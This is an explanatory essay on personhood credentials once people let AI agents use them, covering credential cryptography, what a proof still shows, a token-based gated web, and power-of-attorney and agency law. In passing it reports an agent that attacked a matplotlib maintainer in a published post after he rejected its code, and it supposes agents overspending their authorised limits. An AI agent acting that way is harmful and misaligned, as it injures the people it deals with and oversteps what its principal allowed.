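# Personhood credentials when people let AI agents act for them

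## What is a personhood credential, and how do people hand one to an AI agent?

A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets someone prove to a website or platform that they are a real person, and a different person from its other users, without revealing who they are. An issuer, which might be a government office or a private company, checks that the applicant is a person it has not yet enrolled and gives them one credential. The website or platform that asks for the proof is the service (identity engineers say "relying party"). *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 32 researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT, Oxford and elsewhere, set out this definition. It drew on anonymous credentials, which cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s, and on the "proof of personhood" systems that blockchain communities had been building for some years to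 stop one party from voting many times under different names.

The paper dealt mostly with AI systems that pretend to be people. But by 2026 it had become common for real people to let AI agents use their valid accounts or credentials. An agent is an AI system that takes actions online for someone, such as booking, buying, posting or filing forms. The person it acts for is its principal.

### Why services want to count people

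A restaurant's rating from fifty reviews is useful only if about fifty diners wrote them. Petitions, polls, free trials and ticket sales with a limit per buyer also depend on each participant being a different person. So does any rule that a site enforces by suspending people, since a suspension has little effect on someone who can return in five minutes under a new name. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many to gain more votes, goods or influence than one person is due. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission during its public consultation on repealing net neutrality, the rules on equal treatment of internet traffic.

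The internet's designers gave it no way to establish identity, so each platform improvised its own. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, describes these methods and how they failed in her 2026 essay *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*. CAPTCHAs were tests that people found easier than machines did. They began as distorted letters, followed by the "I'm not a robot" box, which quietly scored mouse movements, and then by behaviour scoring that visitors never saw. AI systems now solve many of them, and bot operators could already get past them by paying people a fraction of a cent per puzzle.

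Different phone numbers have always been weak evidence that two accounts belong to two people, because one person can hold several. Numbers are harder to get than email addresses, and for a while that was enough, but online tools now supply virtual ones.

Some sites went further and asked for a selfie with an identity document. AI tools can produce that picture too, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. Live video is not much safer. An employee at the engineering firm Arup wired about $25.5 million to fraudsters after a video conference in which the finance chief and several colleagues were deepfakes. Even when the document check works, it collects too much. A forum that only wanted to know whether two accounts belonged to the same person ends up with a name, a face and a date of birth.

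Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content do not solve this problem either. Adler and colleagues give the example of an army of fake accounts that only repost what real people have written. These accounts deceive people without posting any AI-generated content.

### How the credential works

Adler and colleagues separate enrolling for a credential, which happens once per issuer, from using it, which can happen at any number of services. They also set two requirements.

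Adler and colleagues call the first requirement "credential limits". The issuer gives each person at most one credential and needs an effective way to check, at enrolment, whether the applicant already has one. The credential must also expire, or its holder must re-authenticate from time to time, so that a thief or a buyer cannot use it indefinitely. The limit deliberately applies per issuer. A single issuer for everyone would count people most exactly, but it would also have a great deal of power over who can take part online. Several issuers give people a choice but make the count looser. Someone who enrols with all *k* issuers that a service accepts can open *k* accounts there, or *k* × *m* if the service allows *m* accounts per credential. Adler and colleagues think this bounded number is good enough, because the deception they fear needs thousands of identities.

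The second requirement is "unlinkable pseudonymity". Each service knows the holder only by a per-service pseudonym, which stays the same each time the person returns. Nobody must be able to match it to the person's pseudonyms at other services, even if services and issuers pool their records. The issuer keeps as little identifying information as it can and does not learn when or where anyone uses a credential. The service learns that its visitor holds a valid credential and, if the visitor agrees, that nobody has used that credential there before.

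Suppose a user named Marta takes her passport to her issuer, say the county licensing office, and a clerk checks that the office has not enrolled her before. To complete enrolment in one common design, her phone generates a long random number, her secret, and the office signs a sealed version of it without seeing the number.

In the evening she joins a discussion forum that asks for proof of personhood. Her phone feeds the secret *s* and the forum's name *d* into a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The result is a string of characters, *p* = *F*(*s*, *d*), that serves as her pseudonym at the forum. Cryptographers often call it a nullifier. The phone sends *p* along with a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a secret this issuer has signed and that *p* is the function's output for that secret and this forum.

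A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. In the usual illustration, you have two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. She holds them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you tell her whether she swapped them. A bluffer would be right half the time, so the chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, your friend is sure that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red. Marta's phone does something similar with arithmetic, in a single message that convinces the forum she holds a signed secret without revealing the secret or the signature.

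The next day she signs up at a second-hand marketplace. The name *d* is different, so *p* is different, and neither site can work out the other's string from its own. If she tries to open a second account at the forum, though, her phone produces the same *p* as before and the forum can refuse her. If the moderators suspend *p*, she cannot come back on that credential. The forum and the marketplace can still match her if she gives both the same email address, or if both recognise her browser by its settings.

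All of this rests on the clerk being right that Marta is one person whom the office has not enrolled before, and issuers differ in what they go by. DiResta calls it the question of where trust lives:

- **Iris or other biometrics:** World, the best-known private issuer, scans the applicant's iris and checks that the resulting code is new to it.
- **State documents:** The applicant shows a passport or driving licence once, often with a test that a live person is holding it, and the issuer converts it into a reusable credential.
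- **Social vouching:** People already in the system vouch for a newcomer, and a scheme such as BrightID analyses the web of connections to judge whether the newcomer is unique.

A trusted device can serve as a fourth anchor, but it shows only that a credential came from a particular piece of hardware, not that a human is holding it. Each method excludes some people. Fingerprints wear down with manual labour, around 850 million people have no official identity document, and vouching works badly for newcomers and the isolated. The 2024 paper's co-authors disagreed about which method was best, and the paper endorses none of them.

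### The two things AI could not do

Adler and colleagues argue that a credential should hold where the selfie failed because AI systems in 2024 could neither pass as a person offline nor break strong cryptography. At some point an applicant has to appear in person, or show a document that someone had to appear in person to get. After that, nobody can forge the issuer's signature without solving mathematical problems for which no efficient method is known. Tobin South, another co-author, said in MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the paper, that AIs cannot turn up at the DMV, the American driving-licence office.

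The second point needs amending. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement said they had found none in the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and that there was no immediate threat to the public. The first point has held up better. Agents now hire people to run errands in the physical world, but a hired person who goes to the licensing office can enrol only as himself.

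An agent doesn't need to do either of these things if its principal gives it access to a credential. Marta did the offline part, her phone does the cryptography, and the proof is genuine whether she or the agent is using the credential.

### Three ways of handing over

Estimates of how many people let AI agents act for them vary widely by source. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's two agents had together passed 10 million weekly users. The agents are Codex, a coding assistant, and ChatGPT Work, which carries out tasks across a person's apps and files. By September 30, OpenAI put the figure at more than 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report. These are the company's own counts and include programmers who never give Codex access to a personal account.

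Surveys differ widely on how many Americans use AI agents. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reported in November that 68% of 2,026 US adults polled by SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, use an agent at least weekly for a personal task. A June survey of 7,675 US adults put current use at 8%, or some 20 million people. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the public relations firm behind the June survey did not disclose how it had defined an agent to respondents, and a difference in definitions probably accounts for much of the gap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

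The simplest way to let an agent act is impersonation, in which the agent uses the principal's own password, open browser session or credential and appears to the service as the principal. The principal has agreed to this, so the term doesn't imply fraud against them. DiResta describes a group chat in which one member's agent, which had access to his WhatsApp, answered a thread on his behalf in a style noticeably unlike his. Somebody asked about it, which probably wouldn't have happened if the agent had written more like him, and it acknowledged at once that it was a bot. The moderator removed it and made the chat humans-only.

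With impersonation, the principal often does not hand over the credential. Marta proves her personhood when she joins the forum, and after that the agent needs only her account. Adler and colleagues anticipate this with the example of a dating site that wants to forbid members from leaving their conversations to an agent. They concede that the site would struggle to notice if a member did so after signing up.

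Delegation gives the agent an authority of its own. The agent shows that it is an agent and that a principal has authorised it, ideally within a scope, which is a list of the acts, amounts and dates the authority covers. AI notetakers that join video meetings under their own label are a rudimentary example. Other participants can see from the label that the notetaker is software and whose place it is taking, but the label alone doesn't prove either. Adler and colleagues imagine a stricter version at an anonymous marketplace, where AI assistants post listings and haggle over prices. Each assistant can prove that it acts for a real person without naming that person. If Marta's assistant cheats a buyer, the marketplace can suspend her ability to send assistants.

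People can also choose to approve each act themselves. The agent finds the train, fills in the passenger's details and stops at the payment page, and Marta then scans her fingerprint on her phone to approve the payment. This is a presence check, which tests that the enrolled person is taking part at that moment. In a Visa survey reported by the trade magazine Chain Store Age, six in ten US consumers said they would not let AI spend any amount without approval, and only 27% said they were comfortable with an agent that spends without limits.

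One person may well use all of these in a day, with an agent that reads her mail through her own login, joins a meeting under its own name and waits for her thumbprint before it buys anything. However it got access, an agent can also drift from acting for its principal to what DiResta calls acting instead of them. For example, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a popular charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who maintains it, rejected the code. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's personal website and published a post that called him weak and insecure. The person who started the agent was hard to trace.

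## What does the credential still prove once an agent holds it?

If matplotlib had required a personhood credential from everyone who submits code, the person behind the agent MJ Rathbun could have supplied one and let the agent carry on. Scott Shambaugh would have learned that an issuer had enrolled someone, but not whether that person had asked for the post about him or even read it. He could at least have blocked the credential's pseudonym, and that person could not have sent another agent back on the same credential.

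### Four claims in one proof

A service that accepts a valid proof may read four different claims into it:

- A distinct person enrolled with the issuer.
- That person is present now.
- That person authorised this act.
- Someone can be sanctioned for it.

When people used websites themselves, the four usually occurred together, and website operators had little reason to ask which of them they relied on. When an agent acts for someone, they can easily occur separately. Marta can authorise a purchase without being present, by telling her agent at breakfast to buy a ticket when sales open at noon. She can also be present without authorising a purchase, if she touches her phone's fingerprint sensor to approve what she thinks is a login while the agent has a payment open.

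The table sets the claims against impersonation, delegation and theft. Theft here includes malicious software that gets at a credential without its holder's consent.

| Claim | Impersonation | Delegation | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distinct person enrolled | True | True, if the agent's authority rests on the credential | True, but the thief has used up the victim's place |
| That person is present now | Unknown | Usually false, and the service knows it | False |
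| That person authorised this act | Unknown | True within the scope | False |
| Someone can be sanctioned | Yes, the principal | Yes, the principal or only this agent | Yes, but it is the victim |

The service cannot tell impersonation from theft. Either way it receives a genuine proof made from Marta's secret.

The cryptography doesn't check whether Marta is present. Her phone makes a proof whenever software with access to the secret requests one. Because credentials need renewing, a valid proof is some evidence that Marta was there at the last renewal, but that may have been months ago. Records of delegation have the same gap. In a draft posted in August 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, Zagarella points out that chains of delegated authority now begin with a key, an account or a workload identity, which is an ID for a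 running program. No standard element establishes that a live person is at the start of the chain.

Whether a service can check an agent's authorisation depends on what the agent shows it. Suppose Marta authorises her agent to buy one second-hand bicycle for at most €200 by Friday. If the agent shows the marketplace these limits, the marketplace can accept an offer of €180 on Thursday and refuse one of €250. If the agent logs in as Marta, the marketplace has no limits to check. If the agent then lists her old bicycle for sale to raise the money, the listing will look like one she posted herself.

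In all three cases, the service can impose a sanction by suspending the per-service pseudonym. After a theft, though, the suspension falls on the victim, who has to convince the service that somebody else did it, even though the service is designed not to know who she is. She can also ask the issuer to cancel the credential and give her a new one. Adler and colleagues point out that quick replacement makes theft less worthwhile, because the thief soon loses the use of the credential, but that if replacement is too easy, people can collect extra credentials by reporting losses.

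### What survives is a count

The first claim holds in every column because Marta's pseudonym at the forum depends only on her secret and the forum's name, not on who or what is operating the phone. If she runs 500 agents and each tries to open a forum account with her credential, all 500 present the same pseudonym, so the forum opens one account and refuses the other 499.

Strictly speaking, the forum counts credentials. An attacker who steals or buys 300 people's credentials gets 300 accounts. The limit stops one person from using software to open many accounts with a single credential, so attackers have to obtain other people's credentials one at a time.

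This works only if the service limits how many accounts one credential can verify. Without a limit, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify many accounts and pass each one to an AI, much as people now solve CAPTCHAs for bot operators. A site could allow each person three accounts, with no visible connection between them, and still keep the farms small.

Adler and colleagues concede that somebody could verify a dating profile and then hand it to an AI that runs a catfishing scam, or post misleading AI-written content from a verified social media account. They reply that the credential still limits the scale. The catfisher has one profile instead of many, and the misleading post gets no boost from other accounts that seem independent but belong to the same person. If the service catches either user, it can also stop them from returning.

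The reply is convincing for the social media case, because faking a consensus takes many accounts. It is weaker for the dating case, because an agent can keep up thousands of conversations from a single profile if the site lets it, while a human catfisher can keep up only a handful in an evening. A credential limits how many identities a person has, so limiting what one identity can do also requires a cap on messages.

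The count is also useful when agents disclose that they are agents. A buyer at an online auction can invent several bidders who all make low offers, so that the seller doubts the item's value. A seller can invent rival bidders to rush a real one. If every bidding agent has to show proof based on a personhood credential, the auction site can see that five bidders act for the same person without learning who that person is.

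### The Clear Human Web

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) derives a formula for what such a count can guarantee. It proposes a part of the public web that sites open only to visitors a person vouches for, whether or not that person is the one visiting. One of the design's five requirements is that people may let programs act for them, within their own quota.

The design starts from identity data that states already hold. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds their state-issued "person identification data" (PID). Each person has one PID per member state. According to a European Commission discussion paper, proving that you hold a PID would be enough to show that you are human, provided a rate limit prevents re-use.

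Any website that asks a wallet for data directly must register under an EU regulation that applies from December 24, 2026, and few blogs or forums will want to do that. A PID is also recognisable each time its holder presents it, so sites could combine their records to track people. Porcelli therefore puts a single registered issuer between the wallet and the sites.

Once per period, say a month, Marta's browser requests a refill from the issuer. The issuer asks her wallet to prove that it holds a valid PID, without revealing her name, birth date or any other detail, and to supply the pseudonym the wallet generated for this issuer. The issuer checks that the state signed the PID and has not revoked it. It records only the pseudonym and how many refills it has served.

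Next, the browser generates *k* random values, which will become tokens, disguises them and sends them to the issuer to sign. The cryptographer David Chaum devised this kind of "blind signature" for electronic payments. It works like signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature comes through onto a slip inside that the issuer never sees. The browser disguises each value by multiplying it by a random factor, then removes the factor from the signature it gets back. Marta now has *k* tokens that anyone can verify as the issuer's but that the issuer would not recognise.

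When she visits a news site, software in front of the site answers her first request with a challenge that names the issuers it accepts. Her browser repeats the request with one token attached. The site checks the token's signature against the issuer's published key, without contacting the issuer, and refuses any token it has seen before. It then opens a session, and she needs another token only if she visits after the session expires. The issuer changes its key at the end of the month, and her unused tokens expire.

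The credential shows the site that a person with a PID vouches for this visitor. The site can't tell whether Marta or her agent is reading, and Porcelli treats that as acceptable.

Porcelli then bounds how many visitors one person can be. Let *N* be the number of distinct visitors that one person can be at one site in one period, where each new session counts as a visitor. Let *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on be the quotas of the issuers that the site accepts. (The letter *k* earlier stood for the number of issuers. Here it is a number of tokens.) Then

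*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ

Every session requires a token that the site has not seen before. The site accepts tokens only from issuers on its list, no issuer signs more than its quota per person, and the tokens expire with the key. These limits do not depend on how anyone on the user's side behaves. Marta has one fewer token whether she uses it herself, gives it to an agent, sells it or loses it to malware.

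Suppose the site accepts two issuers and each gives one token per person per month. Marta enrols with both and runs 500 agents. The site counts them as two visitors. The agents can share the two sessions, but if the site allows 20 pages a minute per session and ends each session after an hour, they can read at most 2 × 20 × 60 = 2,400 pages that month, the same as two agents could.

A quota of one is not practical yet. The tokens work on every site, and a browser must use each one only once to keep visits unlinkable, so a person with two tokens could open only two sessions a month on the entire gated web. An issuer today would have to set *k* well above what ordinary reading needs. At 300 tokens a month from each of two issuers, Marta's agents could appear as 600 visitors to one site. That limit would still hamper an operator who wants a million page views, but it would not make a reader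 count accurate. Porcelli's ideal version replaces the tokens with a pseudonym for each site and period, which reduces *N* to one.

The bound also holds only if every issuer the site accepts is honest and each person has only one pseudonym at each issuer. An issuer that signs without checking, or beyond its quota, lets in unlimited visitors until the sites stop accepting its key.

EU wallets do not meet the second condition. A wallet must generate a pseudonym for any party that asks for one, but the current specification also requires it to let the user hold several pseudonyms at the same party and delete them. Marta can collect her tokens, delete the pseudonym, then present her PID again under a new one and collect as many again. If she collects tokens ten times at each of two issuers, with *k* = 1, she can appear to be 20 different visitors. She may also have more than one wallet, and each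 generates its own pseudonyms. The issuer could count PIDs instead, since it can recognise hers at each refill. That would stop working if wallets presented a different copy each time, a privacy improvement the Commission is discussing.

The several pseudonyms are there on purpose. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, give the example of someone who keeps family purchases and business orders in separate Amazon accounts. They also show how to keep that freedom and cap it. Each person's credential contains a secret seed, and the issuer accepts only one seed per person. The wallet computes

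pseudonym = *F*(seed, site, index)

which is the calculation Marta's phone did for the forum, with a counter added. A site that allows two accounts per person accepts the index values 1 and 2, and the wallet proves in zero knowledge that it has used a real credential's seed. A third pseudonym is then impossible, and the site still can't tell that the first two belong together. According to Porcelli, the Commission's wallet framework keeps a capped pseudonym of this kind as a requirement and considers it necessary in the long run, but the current design does not support it.

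The wallets are also behind schedule. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that three of the 27 member states had launched one, with a deadline of December 24. A Latvian official said this month that practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

Porcelli's tokens also make sanctions harder to enforce. A site that ends Marta's session for abuse can't refuse her next token, because nothing links that token to the ended session. The issuer could refuse her further refills, but it never sees what she does on any site. Porcelli accepts this for reading but says that comments, edits and votes would need the per-site pseudonym.

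### When every comment is valid

Even a perfect count can stop measuring what it used to measure. The following example is invented, and its numbers are only illustrative.

A regional government wants to close a railway line and invites its million adult residents to comment, with a limit of one comment per personhood credential. Reading the proposal and writing a comment takes about an hour. Half a percent of residents do it, so the government receives 5,000 comments. A few years later the government consults on another line. By then many residents have agents that watch for consultations and offer to write a comment for them. 20% of residents accept, and the government receives 200,000 comments.

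Every comment is valid. Each comes from a different enrolled person who authorised it, and the agents disclosed that they were agents. But officials had been using the number of comments to measure how many people cared enough to write. Writing a comment took an hour, so the 5,000 residents who commented were those who thought the matter was worth that time. The count no longer measures this, because commenting through an agent takes only a tap on a phone, or nothing for someone who has told the agent to comment on all transport matters.

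It can also give the opposite answer. Suppose that for the second line, too, 5,000 people would have written without an agent, mostly passengers, and that 80% of them oppose the closure. Suppose the other 195,000 rarely take the train and 60% of them favour the closure because it saves money. Opponents then number 4,000 + 78,000 = 82,000 and supporters 1,000 + 117,000 = 118,000. Support for the closure is 59%, but the old procedure would have shown 20%. The 5,000 people who would have spent an hour writing are 2.5% of the total, and the officials cannot identify them.

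Some would call this an improvement, since an hour's work also kept out people who cared a great deal but had no hour to spare or wrote badly. Adler and colleagues mention a similar effect in welfare, where paperwork keeps many people from getting benefits they are entitled to. It is also true that 118,000 of the region's residents are in favour.

Still, it is hard to say what the 200,000 represent. They are the people who have the right kind of agent and said yes to a prompt, and the way the agent put the question may have influenced their views. The government would learn more about what residents think from a poll of 1,000 people chosen at random. The consultation used to show how strongly some people felt, which polls don't measure well, but the agents have made that harder to see.

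Something similar has happened without agents when it was very easy to take part. Adler and colleagues recall an online poll to name a new flavour of the soft drink Mountain Dew, in which "Hitler did nothing wrong" became one of the leading entries and the organisers had to take the poll down. A limit of one vote per person would have prevented repeat voting, but it would not have stopped a large group of real people from each voting once as a joke.

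The per-person limit doesn't help in the railway example because every resident stayed within it, adding no more than one comment each.

### Which claim each service needs

How much a service loses when agents hold credentials depends on which of the four claims it was relying on.

| Service | Distinct person enrolled | Authorised this act | Present now | Can be sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
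| Ticket sales | Needed | | | |
| Free trials | Needed | | | |
| Petitions | Needed | Needed | | |
| Reviews | Needed | Needed | | Needed |
| Dating | Needed | | Needed | Needed |
| Exams | Needed | | Needed throughout | Needed |
| Votes | Needed | Needed | Needed in secret ballots | |

Ticket sellers are in the best position when an agent holds the credential. If the limit is four tickets per person and Marta's agent buys four for her, the limit has worked. Agents may still buy faster than fans who don't have one. A per-person limit doesn't prevent that, but a draw among everyone who applied on the first day would. The payment needs separate authorisation, which the bank handles.

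Free trials need the same claim but have the same problem as the railway consultation. A company that offers everyone a free month budgets for the small share of people who will bother to sign up. An agent can sign its principal up for every trial once, which is within the limit, and cancel them all on the last day. If most people used agents this way, the company would have to budget for nearly everyone.

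A restaurant reviewer should have eaten at the restaurant, but the credential never proved that. People could always review places they hadn't visited, and an agent makes that easier. The credential still prevents one person from writing fifty of the reviews. It also lets a site permanently block the pseudonym of anyone it catches inventing meals, which matters more when agents make inventing them easy.

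People on a dating site expect the person they might meet to be the one writing to them, and a proof at sign-up is no evidence of that a week later. Adler and colleagues suggest that such sites look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours. An agent can easily be limited to normal hours, so this will catch only users who don't bother to hide the automation. Checking at intervals that the person is present would give the site better evidence, though a person could pass the check and then let the agent resume writing.

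Exams are an even harder case. The examiner needs the candidate to be present throughout and to be the same person who took the course. A per-service pseudonym can help establish that it is the same person. But a candidate can sit in front of the camera with a finger on the sensor and read out answers that an agent displays on another screen, and none of the four claims covers whose work those answers are.

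For a petition, whether a person decided to sign matters more than whether she signed it herself. If Marta reads a petition against closing her library and tells her agent to sign it, the signature reflects her decision, which is what the organisers wanted. If she has told the agent to sign anything it thinks she would agree with, the agent is choosing, and the signature is at best evidence of her general outlook. Under impersonation, the organisers can't tell these two cases apart. Under delegation, they could read the scope of the agent's authority and accept only agents specifically authorised to sign this petition.

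Votes need the same authorisation, and public elections usually need more. A voter who can hand over her credential can also be pressured into giving it to an employer or husband, and polling booths exist partly so that she votes alone. Many associations and companies are less strict and let a member who can't attend a meeting appoint someone to vote in her place, using a signed form that names the person and the meeting.

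## What does power of attorney show about letting another act for you?

A power of attorney is a document in which one person (the principal) authorises another (the attorney) to act for her in law. It closely resembles the form that lets a member vote through someone else at one meeting. The attorney is usually a relative and need not be a lawyer. Legislators and courts have had a long time to decide what happens when an attorney goes too far, when the principal changes her mind, or when a bank clerk doubts the document.

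The main US text on power of attorney is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) drafted for states to adopt. The Michigan Legislature enacted it as the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023). In England and Wales, Parliament created the "lasting power of attorney" in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*.

### How the document works

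Suppose Ilse wants her daughter, Marta, to look after her money. Under the Uniform Act, Ilse signs a document that names Marta, and if she signs in front of a notary, the law presumes that her signature is genuine. The optional standard form lists thirteen subjects, such as real property, taxes and banks, and Ilse initials the ones she wants Marta to handle. She doesn't have to spell out what each subject covers, because the statute defines them at length.

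A general grant never includes certain powers, such as making gifts, changing who receives an account or pension when Ilse dies, and passing the authority on to someone else. Ilse has to initial each of these separately, below a warning in capitals, because they could empty her estate or change who inherits it. English law is stricter. The attorney can make only gifts of a reasonable size, either on occasions such as birthdays and weddings or to charities the donor might have supported. A lasting power cannot let the attorney appoint a substitute. AI agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, and an ordinary login has no rule about whether they may.

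Marta takes on duties as soon as she starts to use the power. Ilse cannot waive three of them: Marta must follow what she knows of Ilse's reasonable expectations (or otherwise act in Ilse's best interest), act in good faith, and stay within the authority Ilse gave her. Unless the document says otherwise, she must also be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest, take ordinary care, and record every receipt and payment. She must show the records only if Ilse, a court or one of a few others asks, and then normally within 30 days. If she breaks the rules, she must restore what Ilse lost and repay any legal costs she charged to Ilse.

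The standard form also includes instructions for signing. Marta writes her mother's name, then "by", her own signature and "as Agent". Anyone who reads this can see that Marta signed on her mother's behalf.

Ilse can revoke the power at any time while she has the mental capacity to do so. It also ends when she dies or when its purpose is complete. If the attorney is her husband, his authority ends when either files for divorce, unless the document provides otherwise. The passage of time alone does not end the power, so a bank cannot reject it merely because Ilse signed it fifteen years ago.

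Revoking a power of attorney is hard because a bank that hasn't heard about the revocation can go on honouring the document. If Ilse tells Marta on Monday that it is revoked, and Marta withdraws €2,000 on Tuesday before the bank knows, the withdrawal stands and Ilse has to recover the money from Marta. To be safe, Ilse must tell everyone who might see a copy.

Under the older common law, a power of attorney lapsed when the principal lost capacity, which is when many people need it most. Under the Uniform Act, it stays in force by default. Ilse can also choose a "springing" power that starts only when, say, a doctor certifies that she can no longer manage. In a national survey of lawyers, 61% said clients preferred a power that starts at once, and 23% said clients preferred a springing one. An English lasting power gives no authority until it is registered, and an attorney for health and welfare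 can decide only when the donor cannot, or when the attorney reasonably believes the donor cannot.

Once Ilse loses capacity, she can't supervise or dismiss Marta. The Uniform Act therefore lets others ask a court to review what Marta does, including Ilse's spouse and descendants, her caregiver, and a bank that Marta has asked to accept the power of attorney. An AI agent running on Ilse's login would also keep paying her bills after a stroke, but there is no such list of people who may check on it.

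### The bank's side

A power of attorney is useful only if strangers honour it, and often they wouldn't. In the lawyers' survey, which drew 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions, 63% of respondents occasionally had trouble getting one accepted and 17% frequently did. Most respondents specialised in estates and elder law, so they probably see more difficult cases than other lawyers do. NCCUSL responded by requiring banks and others to accept the attorney's authority and, in exchange, not requiring them to investigate her.

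A bank that accepts a notarised power of attorney in good faith can treat it as valid even if the signature turns out to be forged, Ilse has revoked the power or Marta is exceeding her authority. The bank loses this protection only if the employee handling the transaction actually knows of the problem. So the principal bears most of the risk. If the clerk is unsure, he can ask Marta to certify the facts under penalty of perjury, or ask for a translation or a lawyer's opinion.

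He can't put her off for long. The bank has seven business days to accept the document or ask for one of those items, and five more once it receives what it asked for. It can't insist that Ilse fill in the bank's own form instead. It may refuse if:

- it would not have had to do the same business with Ilse herself;
- the transaction would conflict with federal law;
- it knows that the power has ended;
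- Marta refuses to supply the certification, translation or opinion;
- it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or doesn't cover the act;
- it has reported suspected abuse by Marta to the protective services, or knows that someone else has.

If the bank refuses for any other reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs of getting that order. States can choose to apply the penalty only to the standard form. Delaware's version, reproduced in FindLaw's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged personal power of attorney*, also makes the bank liable for damages.

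In English law, registering a lasting power of attorney protects people who deal with the attorney. If the power was registered but never valid, a transaction with the attorney still holds for the other party, provided they didn't know the power was invalid. If the attorney sold property, a later buyer is also protected if the attorney's sale was completed within 12 months of registration.

Personhood schemes have no such rules. When an agent presents itself at a marketplace on Marta's behalf, no rule settles what the marketplace may rely on, how long it has to decide or who bears the loss if the agent had no authority. The marketplace can also turn the agent away, whereas a bank under the Uniform Act couldn't refuse to deal with Marta merely because it preferred to deal with her mother. In a case about the AI company Perplexity, a court distinguished the user's permission from the merchant's,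 according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction*. A user can authorise an agent to shop for her even if the shop prohibits that agent.

The bank gave up much of its freedom to refuse Marta, and in return it doesn't have to investigate her. That is tolerable partly because Marta is a person, who can certify facts under penalty of perjury and whom Ilse's family can sue. Neither is true of an AI agent, so the bank's case doesn't show that shops should have to admit agents. A marketplace that had to admit one would need some other protection, such as a claim against the principal.

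### Three ways to be bound

The law of agency, which governs attorneys, employees and other human representatives, distinguishes several ways in which one person's act can bind another. An example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) can illustrate all of them. At three in the afternoon, a manager hands her assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She tells him it's urgent and picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75.

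**Actual authority** covers whatever the assistant reasonably believes his manager wants, based on what she has told or shown him. She never mentioned FedEx, but the document was urgent and she set no price limit, so Desai and Riedl conclude that he probably had implied authority, the unspoken part of actual authority.

Suppose a month later the manager tells him not to spend more than $100 on a delivery without asking her. She doesn't tell the courier company, which has billed her for his bookings for years. He forgets and books another delivery at $150. He had no actual authority this time, but he had **apparent authority**, because her conduct gave the company good reason to think he was allowed to book it. She owes the company $150 and can take the matter up with him.

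The appearance of authority has to come from the principal. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* illustrates apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a distributor that she may sign contracts for the bar. Her word alone would not be enough, but the bar's decision to make her manager might be. Likewise, an AI agent's claim to act for Marta would not be enough for a marketplace to rely on.

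Suppose the assistant ignores the limit and hires a motorcycle courier for $400 from a firm that has never heard of his manager. She had not authorised this, and she had done nothing to make the firm think she had. But when she learns what he did, she is delighted that the document arrived and tells the firm to send her the bill. Her approval after the event is called **ratification**, and the law treats the act as if she had authorised it from the start. She can't keep the benefit and refuse to pay. If she had rejected the hire at once, the firm would have had to claim against the assistant.

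Ratification can also depend on whether the representative disclosed that he was acting for someone else. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* discusses an English case, *Keighley, Maxted & Co v Durant*, in which a man bought wheat in his own name above the price his principals had set. They approved the purchase, then backed out. The House of Lords held in 1901 that they were not bound, because he had never told the seller he was buying for anyone else. American law is less strict on this point.

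Suppose Marta's AI agent may spend up to €200 on a second-hand bicycle but pays €250. If the agent showed the marketplace its spending limit, the marketplace can hardly claim that it was misled. If the agent logged in as Marta, using access she had given it, the marketplace saw only Marta. A court would probably be less sympathetic to her in that case, though the statutes on electronic signatures also matter. If she rides the bicycle to work for a month before complaining, she has very likely accepted the purchase anyway.

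### Acts that nobody can do for you

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists decisions that no one may make under it for a person who lacks capacity, even if her lasting power of attorney clearly allows them. They include consenting to marriage, sexual relations or an adoption, and deciding how to vote in a public election or referendum. In most legal systems, an attorney also cannot make a will or swear an oath as the principal.

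The reasons an attorney can't do these things differ. A person who swears an oath commits herself to the truth of what she knows, and she can go to prison if she lies. Marta can swear that Ilse appointed her, but not that Ilse saw a car run a red light, because she would be vouching for Ilse's memory. A will takes effect when its maker can no longer correct it, so an attorney's mistake or theft would be permanent. Marriage depends on the couple's own consent. A public vote is meant to be equal and secret, and collecting other people's votes would undermine both.

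Almost all of these have exceptions. The English Court of Protection can make a "statutory will" for an adult who lacks capacity. Britain and France let a voter who can't get to the polling station appoint a proxy, and most companies let shareholders do the same. Shareholders' votes depend on how much they have invested and are seldom secret, so there is less equality and secrecy to protect. The Uniform Act leaves company proxies to company law.

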